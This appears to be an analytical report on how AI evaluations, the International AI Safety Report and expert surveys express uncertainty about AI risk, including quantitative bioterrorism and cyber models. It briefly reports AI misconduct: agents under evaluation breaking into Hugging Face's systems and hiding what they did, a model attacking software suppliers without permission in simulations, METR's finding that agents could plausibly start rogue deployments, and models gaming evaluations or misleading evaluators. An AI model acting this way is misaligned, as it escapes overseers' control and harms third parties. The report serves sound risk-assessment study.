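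Pooling reduces the average error when the skills are related, because a very high score on ten tasks is often partly luck. But if the model is much better at one dangerous skill than at the others, the pooled estimate for that skill will be too low until testers have enough results to show the difference. Pooling also raises very low scores. With k at 20, a model that fails all ten tasks gets an estimate of 33%, which is more cautious than zero.

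Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores as 47% on coding, from 1,257 questions, and 84% on reasoning, from 6,768 questions. A simple average over all the questions would give about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two subject scores, with a wide interval because those scores differ so much.

They also warn that conventional error bars are much narrower than their intervals and may encourage overconfidence, but they are comparing bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. Conventional 95% intervals for coding and reasoning are almost the same as theirs, so pooling makes little difference to either subject with this much data.

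They also use a doubtful rule for deciding that two models perform equally well, which is that one model's interval must lie entirely inside the other's. A model that passes 100 of 200 tasks has an interval of about 43% to 57%, and one that passes five of ten has an interval of about 23% to 77%. Under the rule they are equivalent, although the second model's true pass rate could easily be 30% or 70%. To show that two models are about equally good, a tester needs a narrow interval for the difference between them.

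*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by CAISI statisticians Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. A model that always solves 20 of 40 tasks and never solves the others has an accuracy of exactly 50% on those tasks, but the interval for its accuracy on similar tasks is roughly 35% to 65%. The second measure is the relevant one for safety, since an attacker's tasks won't be on the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

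*Few Trials, Many Metrics*, a paper from November 2026, uses a method related to partial pooling to reduce the number of attempts needed. It reports that five attempts per task gave estimates close to those from 80 attempts.

### Words without a scale

The British institute has a defined seven-level scale for the skill a cyber task requires, from no cybersecurity skills to those of a well-resourced nation state. The joint reports of 2024 and the 2026 evaluations of V4 and K3 contain no comparable scale for likelihood or confidence, although British intelligence analysts have a scale for each.

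Numbers and intervals are usually better than words for reporting test scores, so the lack of a scale for words like "likely" matters most where the institutes go beyond their measurements. In the o1 report, the British institute said that the earlier o1-preview had warned users when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and had advised them how to avoid this. The institute did not repeat the test on o1, but thought o1 was "likely" to have a similar ability because it did better on automated tasks in the same area. On the intelligence analysts' yardstick, "likely" means a chance of about 55% to 75%. The institute may have meant a much higher chance, and it did not rate its confidence.

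"Significantly" causes a similar problem in the K3 assessment, where the institutes use it for K3's results on both the software flaws and the simulated network. On the software flaws, the difference between zero successes and an average of 20 out of 41 is statistically significant by any usual standard. For the simulated network, the institutes report averages of 17 and 28.5 steps without uncertainty intervals, so readers can't tell whether "significantly" refers to a statistical test or just means "a lot".

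More often, the institutes compare a model with earlier ones. In 2026 UK AISI said GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks. It also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Readers can understand such comparisons without a scale, but a ranking doesn't show how close any of the models is to causing serious harm.

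### Leaving the risk to others

An institute that reports only what AI models can do doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are or judge whether its threat models are complete. Readers therefore learn how uncertain its measurements are, but not how uncertain it is about attackers and threat models, or whether its experts would disagree about the risk.

Some of that judgement may be private. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings on Sonnet or o1. It wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested over 30 models and until then had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Officials may therefore know much more than the public about which results worried the testers.

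The institutes have good reasons for restraint. They often test an unfinished model for a short time, and the developer may change it before release. If they called a model safe, the developer could treat this as official approval. The institutes may also depend on developers' goodwill for access to models. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. If an institute regularly published unwelcome risk ratings, more developers might do the same, although nothing in Ticong's account suggests this was Anthropic's reason.

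On the other hand, few outsiders are better placed than these institutes to judge the risk, because few others can consult people who deal with real attacks. For the o1 report, specialists from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

If an institute doesn't judge the risk, others will, often with less knowledge of the tests. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote that the Sonnet results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". In NIST's announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", a conclusion that benchmark scores alone can't establish.

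In the K3 assessment, as well as reporting scores, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They added that their simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms and contained a deliberate route for the attack. The conclusion gives companies with poorly defended networks a specific reason to worry, though it does not estimate how often such attacks will happen.

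## How does the International AI Safety Report handle uncertainty and the "evidence dilemma"?

The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about AI risk in general, whereas a system card or an institute's test report covers one model or a few. It expresses uncertainty mostly in ordinary prose, by describing the evidence, listing what is missing and setting out the positions of experts who disagree. In 2025 it named the problem that this uncertainty creates for governments the "evidence dilemma".

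### Possible futures

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) called the future of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, "remarkably uncertain". The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), said the pace of further advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said many aspects of AI's development "remain deeply uncertain".

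Readers can't treat "remarkably" and "deeply" as points on a scale. The editions also differ in scope. The 2025 report covered topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, some of them well documented. The 2026 report left these out to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where scientific understanding is weakest. A narrower report on less understood subjects will sound more uncertain even if knowledge has improved.

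Knowledge about the pace of AI progress seems to have improved a little. In 2024, some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome. By 2026, the International AI Safety Report said that most experts expected AI to keep improving, but that progress could still plausibly plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

The 2026 edition illustrates that range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which run from stagnation to acceleration. Scenarios help officials plan for futures they might otherwise ignore, but a reader may assume that each of the four has a one-in-four chance. A government considering a measure that is useful only if progress accelerates needs to know whether the chance of that is 5% or 50%, and scenarios don't provide probabilities. The 2026 edition therefore also includes forecasts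 made with the Forecasting Research Institute.

Some of the uncertainty comes from publication delays. The January 2025 report covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks from o3, and marked the affected findings with a symbol pointing to the note. He later introduced shorter updates between editions because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The first came out in October 2025. The second followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

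### Disagreement among the experts

The first two reports say that their contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and sometimes describe the positions. The January 2025 edition reports that some experts find it implausible that society will lose control of AI within the next several years, some find it likely, and others consider it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe.

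This is more informative than "experts disagree", and more than most developers disclose about arguments among their staff. But the summary does not give the number of experts in each group, so it would be equally true whether nine in ten found loss of control implausible or likely.

The interim report also attributes much of the disagreement among experts to their different views on how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks and how well those steps will work. Two experts could therefore agree about the technology and still give very different estimates of the risk. For example, both might think a certain disaster has a 20% chance without safeguards and a 2% chance with them. If one thinks governments are 90% likely to require the safeguards and the other thinks 10%, their overall estimates are 3.8% and 18.2%. A government deciding whether to require the safeguards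 needs the two figures on which they agree, but a survey of only the overall risk would show a nearly fivefold disagreement.

Members of the interim report's advisory panel, whom governments and international bodies had nominated, could have their remaining objections printed at the end. Both printed objections came from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also wanted more on human rights and the effects on society. Neither objection disputes how likely a risk is, so the procedure did not show how divided the panel was on that question.

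It is also unclear whose judgement the reports express. A disclaimer in the 2024 and 2025 editions states that the text does not represent the views of the chair or of any particular contributor. The wording has been "does not necessarily represent" since the November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Such disclaimers are normal for a synthesis by about a hundred people, but it is hard to tell how much confidence a text expresses when none of its authors has to agree with it.

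### Two risks through the editions

The series has covered biological weapons and loss of control from the beginning. The October 2025 entries come from the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025).

| Edition | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "No strong evidence" that current AI poses this risk | Broad consensus that current AI lacks the necessary capabilities |
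| January 2025 | Some ability to give instructions and troubleshooting help for known weapons | Same consensus, with "modest" advances in relevant capabilities |
| October 2025 | AI "could soon assist" people making weapons, on limited and contested evidence | A few demonstrations, mostly in laboratories, of models misleading their evaluators |
| February 2026 | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and developers could not exclude that it would help novices | Current AI lacks the capabilities, but tests may miss dangerous ones |

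#### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons grew between editions, mostly through comparisons of AI systems with human experts. In 2024, the few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. By January 2025, experiments had found that an AI system's plans for producing biological weapons were sometimes better than those of human experts with internet access, and one company had raised its risk assessment from "low" to "medium". The October update cited a study in which models were better than 94% of the virologists tested at solving problems with laboratory protocols.

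All of this evidence concerns written work, and the International AI Safety Report left open what difference AI would make to someone trying to build a weapon. The January 2025 edition said that building one would still take substantial additional resources and expertise, and that a full assessment was difficult because much of the relevant research is classified. In October 2025, the Report described "significant debate" about whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers. The February 2026 edition said it was still hard to assess how much material barriers hold such attackers back. A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues addressed part of that question, but it came out the same month, too late for an edition that covers evidence published before December 2025.

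The burden of proof changed more. The 2024 report stressed the lack of strong evidence that AI posed the risk, and used "hard to rule out" only for future large-scale threats. The 2026 report stressed that developers had been unable to rule out the risk in models already on sale. Test scores had risen in the meantime, which justifies some of the change in tone. But the two statements are compatible, and a reader who compared only the summaries might wrongly think researchers had found that AI helps novices make weapons.

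Bengio and colleagues' October update avoids this problem by noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had neither confirmed nor ruled out the dangerous abilities that prompted their 2025 precautions.

The 2026 edition's list of key developments also includes the developers' precautions, next to the advances that prompted them. The companies took these precautions based on the same tests, so the precautions aren't independent evidence of danger. The reports help readers notice this kind of overlap by marking with an asterisk any source published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. In the October update, all five sources cited on how AI could help with weapons work have an asterisk.

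#### Loss of control

The report's account of loss of control changed partly because it redefined the term. In 2024 the term meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems even if they were clearly causing harm. In 2025 it meant "hypothetical future scenarios" in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2026 summary keeps this definition but drops the words "hypothetical future".

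That summary also says that current systems lack the capabilities to pose the risk. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If tests can miss such capabilities, the first claim needs other evidence, such as the many basic errors that AI agents still make in ordinary use. In 2024 and 2025, the report at least described that claim as a "broad consensus", which tells readers that it is a judgement.

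Bengio also co-chairs a newer body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 expert members. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

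Under the panel's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they can no longer steer, limit or halt it reliably. This is easier to meet than the definition in Bengio's reports, since people might be unable to stop a system reliably but still stop it eventually, as they did here. A reader comparing the February and September documents could therefore overestimate how much had changed. But the incident was also a kind of evidence that earlier editions lacked, because the October update had found mainly theoretical models and laboratory experiments.

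The panel offers two interpretations of the incident. The more ordinary one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

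### Why there is no scale

The IPCC grades its findings for likelihood and confidence on a defined scale, but no edition of the International AI Safety Report does. Though the interim and first full reports don't mention the IPCC, they give a relevant reason. A scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged", so in many cases they offered a snapshot of current understanding instead of confident views.

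This is a good reason not to state likelihoods, but a weaker one not to grade the evidence, since the IPCC's system can report limited evidence and low agreement. Its terms would fit several of the findings quite well. In January 2025 there was high agreement that current AI could not cause a loss of control, but low agreement, on limited evidence, about the following years. For scams and fake sexual images, there was robust evidence that harm occurs, but reliable figures on how often were lacking. The report makes these distinctions in prose, so readers have to find them one at a time and can't easily compare risks.

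In a note to the interim report, Bengio wrote that the next edition should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were, given their methods. The later editions partly did this. Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 introduction that robust empirical evidence now exists on harm from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Evidence on other risks, especially those that depend on future capabilities, relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Each section of that edition also lists gaps in the evidence.

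The October update includes a graded phrase taken from a British cyber agency. It reports the agency's prediction that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyberattacks more effective. On the British intelligence scale, "almost certain" expresses likelihood, which analysts rate separately from confidence. The update merges the two by calling the percentage "confidence".

### The evidence dilemma

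The term "evidence dilemma" entered the series with Bengio's January 2025 report. Because AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks without a large body of scientific evidence. Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave policymakers unprepared when the harm arrives. The report's example of a sudden risk is students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

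The writers have since reworded both sides of the dilemma, and the United Nations panel stated its own version in July 2026.

| Text | If governments act early | If governments wait |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, key findings | Measures may be "ineffective or unnecessary" | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation may become impossible |
| January 2025, summary | Measures may be unnecessary | Society may be vulnerable to risks that emerge rapidly |
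| February 2026, summary | Ineffective measures may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable to serious harm |
| February 2026, introduction | Measures may be "ineffective or even harmful" | Societies may be vulnerable to potential risks |
| July 2026, UN panel | Not mentioned | It may be too late to act |

The International AI Safety Report made a stronger case against early action in 2026 than in 2025. The 2025 edition warned that early measures might be unnecessary, which would waste money. The 2026 edition warned that they might do harm, or become entrenched and stay in place after people have learned that they don't work. Its warning about waiting was milder, because it no longer said that mitigation might become impossible. The 2025 edition attributed the dilemma mostly to the pace and unpredictability of AI, while the 2026 edition put more weight on how long it takes to collect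 and assess evidence about AI's effects.

On the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents the evidence dilemma as something closer to a warning. It says that policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear it "may be too late to act on it". This version gives no reason to hesitate before acting. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio added that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Like "cannot rule out", this wording is compatible with almost any probability of such harm.

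The 2025 edition also describes two kinds of policy that "may reduce this dilemma". Under one, new evidence of a risk triggers measures that a company or government has chosen beforehand. The other requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The two place the burden of proof on opposite sides, so if the evidence stays unclear, the developer can go ahead under the first but not the second.

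### The dilemma as a decision

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, helps show what the dilemma depends on. Suppose a harm would cost society 100, and a safety measure that costs 5 would cut that harm in half. If the probability of the harm is p, then

net benefit = p × 50 − 5

The measure is worth taking if p is above 10%. An expert who puts p at 2% expects a net loss of 4, and one who puts it at 30% expects a net gain of 10. They will recommend opposite policies even if they share the same values and agree about everything else.

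To resolve this, they need to agree only on whether the probability is above or below 10%, which descriptions such as "implausible" and "modest likelihood" leave unclear. The break-even point also depends on the other numbers. If the harm were 1,000, it would fall to 1%, and every expert whose estimate is between 2% and 30% would support the measure. People who think loss of control deserves attention at a modest likelihood reason this way. But if the measure cuts the harm by only a tenth, the break-even point for a harm of 100 rises to 50%, and none of those experts would support it.

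Waiting a year adds two considerations, which are what the government might learn and what might happen in the meantime. Suppose it thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right. Its own estimate is then 16%, and committing to the measure now has an expected net benefit of 3. Suppose also that a year's research would show for certain which expert is right. The government could then adopt the measure only if the answer is 30%. The cost of waiting is that a share w of the danger falls within that year, when there is no protection. The expected net benefit of waiting is

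0.5 × (15 × (1 − w) − 5) = 5 − 7.5w

This is better than 3 as long as less than about 27% of the danger falls within the year.

Research is rarely so conclusive. If the study gives the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting is better only when less than about 10% of the danger falls within the year. If nobody does research, the government learns nothing, so waiting is always worse than acting now.

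If the measure is reversible, the government has a third option. Suppose the measure costs 1 a year for five years. The government can adopt it now and drop it after a year if the study favours the lower estimate.

| Policy | w = 5% | w = 20% | w = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Wait for a conclusive study | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Wait for a study that is right 80% of the time | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
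| Start now, review after a conclusive study | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Start now, review after a study that is right 80% of the time | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Starting now and reviewing is better than committing in every column, and better than waiting unless very little of the danger falls within the year. The word "entrenching" in the 2026 edition therefore matters, because much of the case against early action depends on how hard the measure would be to repeal. People can study that without knowing anything about future AI. In practice, governments often find rules hard to withdraw once officials and companies have organised themselves around them.

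The calculation leaves out a lot. The government has to guess w, and experts who disagree about the pace of AI will also disagree about w. Part of the gap between 2% and 30% may also come from different expectations about regulation. If so, the experts disagree less about the measure than their figures suggest.

### The debate over evidence-based policy

Some people want firmer evidence before governments impose binding rules. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have set safety requirements for the most expensive AI models. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not informed by empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that drastic measures designed to control a future superintelligence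 would make matters much worse if AI develops like other technologies. They want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. In terms of the calculation, they doubt both that p is high and that the measures would work as intended.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply to such demands in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that policy needs evidence but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Researchers can more readily study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and companies control much of the information about their own models. They also point to the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, where calls for more evidence helped delay regulation.

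The historical comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not help much in judging whether a particular AI risk is real. People also demanded more evidence about dangers that never appeared, and those cases are less well remembered. The point about measurement is stronger, because if a severe risk has no precedent and the best information about it is secret, one would expect weak public evidence whether the danger is large or small.

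Casper and his co-authors want the first rules to produce evidence, and do not conclude that governments should regulate on suspicion. Their 15 goals include registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. They recommend incentives to test models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, legal protection for outside researchers and monitoring of harm once models are in use. California did much of this in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

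The two sides overlap in membership as well as in their proposals. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor have all been in the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan is one of its senior advisers. The Report makes no policy recommendations. The interim edition came closest in its conclusion, which used the precautionary principle, usually an argument for acting before proof, to support an "urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

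Rules that generate evidence are the most attractive response to the dilemma, because they are fairly inexpensive, relatively easy to reverse and useful whichever experts turn out to be right. They also make waiting more worthwhile, since governments learn nothing by waiting if no research is done in the meantime. But by themselves these rules offer little protection while the evidence is being gathered. If a large share of the danger is in the near future, a government that only collects reports may get them too late to act. Some evidence will never be available, such as results from a trial in which novices try to build a real biological weapon.

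Such rules also do not determine how much evidence is enough for stronger measures. Unless a government decides this beforehand, the same argument can restart with each new study. The early warning systems in the January 2025 edition were meant to avoid this by setting the trigger in advance. In November 2026, however, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had met one such trigger, for the automation of AI research, while the company's public position was that they had not.

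## Do any of the documents put a number on the chance of harm?

Developers and government institutes publish many test scores but hardly any probabilities of harm. Most of the available probabilities come from surveys, outside researchers' models and remarks by company staff. They concern very different events, so two percentages that look comparable may not be.

### The nearest things to a number

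The International AI Safety Report repeated a British agency's prediction, made with 95–100% confidence, that AI would make cyberattacks more effective. The prediction did not include an amount of damage. OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths and dollar losses but does not give its probability.

The February 2026 Risk Report includes a figure of 50% for how much sabotage might proportionally increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Anthropic used the figure to show how bad successful sabotage would be, not to estimate how likely it is. The expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophes the sabotage made more likely.

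Anthropic described two extreme cases in words. It would consider such an impact "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have been somewhere between the two, but the only indication of where is the final rating, "very low but not negligible".

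METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust.

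The usual complaint about such wording is that it hides the difference between a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. METR's assessment covered one month. If the chance stayed the same every month, 0.01% would add up to about 0.1% over a year, and 1% to about 11%. "Plausibly" also describes whether the agents were able and inclined to act, not whether they would act or whether anyone would be hurt. A reader could think the agents quite likely had the means, motive and opportunity, and still think serious harm very unlikely.

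### Marginal and absolute risk

Anyone giving a probability of harm would also have to specify which developers' systems it covers. Anthropic distinguishes the "marginal" risk that its own systems add from the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one of them. In this invented example, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.1% without any of the models and 0.6% with at least one. Each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, because the attacker could use one of the other four models. But together the companies have raised the chance by half a percentage point.

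Sabotage works differently, because a misaligned model inside one company does not replace one inside another. If each of the five companies has an independent 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, each one's marginal risk is about 0.1% and the absolute risk is about 0.5%.

In the detailed sections on sabotage and non-novel weapons in its February report, Anthropic describes both the marginal and the absolute risk as "very low but not negligible." Both descriptions may be true, since the phrase is broad enough to cover figures that differ several-fold. A separate number for each would show how much of the risk depends on what other companies do.

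### Estimates by company staff

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much higher figure, 25%, when asked at an event in September 2025 how likely AI is to end in disaster, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025). The article calls the outcome "society-ending", but in the words it quotes, Amodei doesn't say what would happen or by when. His description could cover a lasting dictatorship as well as human extinction.

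The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk.

These figures do not contradict Anthropic's ratings, because Amodei and Hubinger were talking about AI in general, including future systems, while the ratings cover the company's present models with their safeguards. But someone who read only the Risk Report would not learn that senior staff think AI in general is so dangerous.

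### Surveys of experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a large group of experts about defined levels of harm. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, with a chance to read one another's reasons and revise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, defined the levels across ten types of harm, including these two:

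| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. For "dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons development, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average estimate was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

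The confidence interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how likely that opinion is to be right. Saeri and colleagues likewise describe the figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They add that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

The 21.5% also covers outcomes with fewer than a million deaths, because a $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic too, and experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A loss of that size is a much lower bar than a million deaths, at least by the usual ways of valuing lives.

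The 24 figures can't be combined into a total either, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could come under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks. If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10% and six of 5% would mean an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but the overlap means they aren't independent. The survey is therefore more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating the total.

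Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked about a narrower event, an epidemic in 2028 that people cause and that kills more than 100,000. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. According to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave these probabilities:

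| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had accepted that this would mean a fivefold increase in risk, so they should have raised their estimates to about 1.5%, unless they concluded from o3's result that the test was a worse guide to real danger than they had thought.

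The estimates for the two middle conditions are also hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus is a far greater achievement than doing well on a written test, yet the median expert associated it with a slightly lower risk. The difference may be noise, but it is still a reason to doubt the second digit of such estimates.

### A bioterrorism model, step by step

Quantitative risk models break this kind of judgement into parts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled an attack in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Anthropic cited the study in its February report when it wrote that AI could materially increase the likelihood of chemical and biological attacks, but did not repeat any of the study's percentages.

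The model compares today's baseline with a future AI system that coaches people in the laboratory and helps them plan an attack. A system would meet this description if a randomised trial found that it enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus, and if an expert panel rated the attack plans written with its help as satisfactory. Righetti assumes no new safeguards. Where the table below gives two figures for an input, the second is for the scenario with this AI system.

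| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share able to make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| O: share "caught or stopped" | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: attempts per year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Two further inputs are the same for everyone. An attack has a 20% chance (E) of growing into an epidemic, with a range of 10% to 40%, and such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. For small probabilities, the yearly chance of an epidemic is roughly

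E × the sum over the three groups of A × L × (1 − O) × R

Righetti ran simulations that drew values from the inputs' ranges, then asked six experts and five skilled forecasters for their own estimates. The brackets contain 90% ranges.

| Result | Baseline | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
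| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The top of each of Righetti's ranges for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 70 to 90 times the bottom. For expected deaths, the top is about 250 times the bottom. The baseline range for the chance of an epidemic extends above the central estimate for the AI scenario. The relative increase is probably better established than the estimate for either scenario, because the two scenarios share several uncertain inputs. For example, if three times as many people in every group would attempt an attack, both probabilities would triple and the ratio between them would stay at about seven.

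Because Righetti published the inputs, readers can check the arithmetic, which they couldn't do with a rating of "very low". Multiplying the rounded figures gives about 0.17% for the baseline, close to the published result, but 2.4% for the AI scenario, where the published result is 1.0%. Simulations need not match such a product exactly. But if O is the share who *avoid* being stopped, the AI figure becomes 1.4%, much closer to the published one, and the baseline stays at 0.17%. That reading would also explain why the biology PhDs have the higher percentage, though it may be wrong.

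The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues roughly tests whether the AI models of mid-2025 had reached this scenario. Novices with AI completed the three core tasks slightly less often than those without it. A simple 95% interval for the difference is about −9 to +6 percentage points, which excludes a gain of ten points. The trial can't show which scenario applies now, because its participants were not a sample of science graduates and developers have since released much stronger models.

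### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this type, mostly at the research organisation SaferAI. In each, the expected yearly loss is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at the step before. Murray and colleagues estimated how these factors change as AI systems solve harder tasks on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For each factor in a ransomware attack on a smaller company, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Each simulation took all its estimates from one expert. This preserves the effect of an expert being pessimistic about every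 factor, which mixing different experts' answers would partly cancel out.

Collecting thousands of estimates from people would have taken too long, so an AI model simulated five experts with different backgrounds to produce the estimates for the other scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, where its estimates could be compared with those of human experts, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The total increase in risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times the model's figure.

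In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce risk in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### The case for numbers and the case against

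Numbers make estimates comparable, provided that they describe the same event over the same period. The ones above mostly do not:

| Estimate | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |
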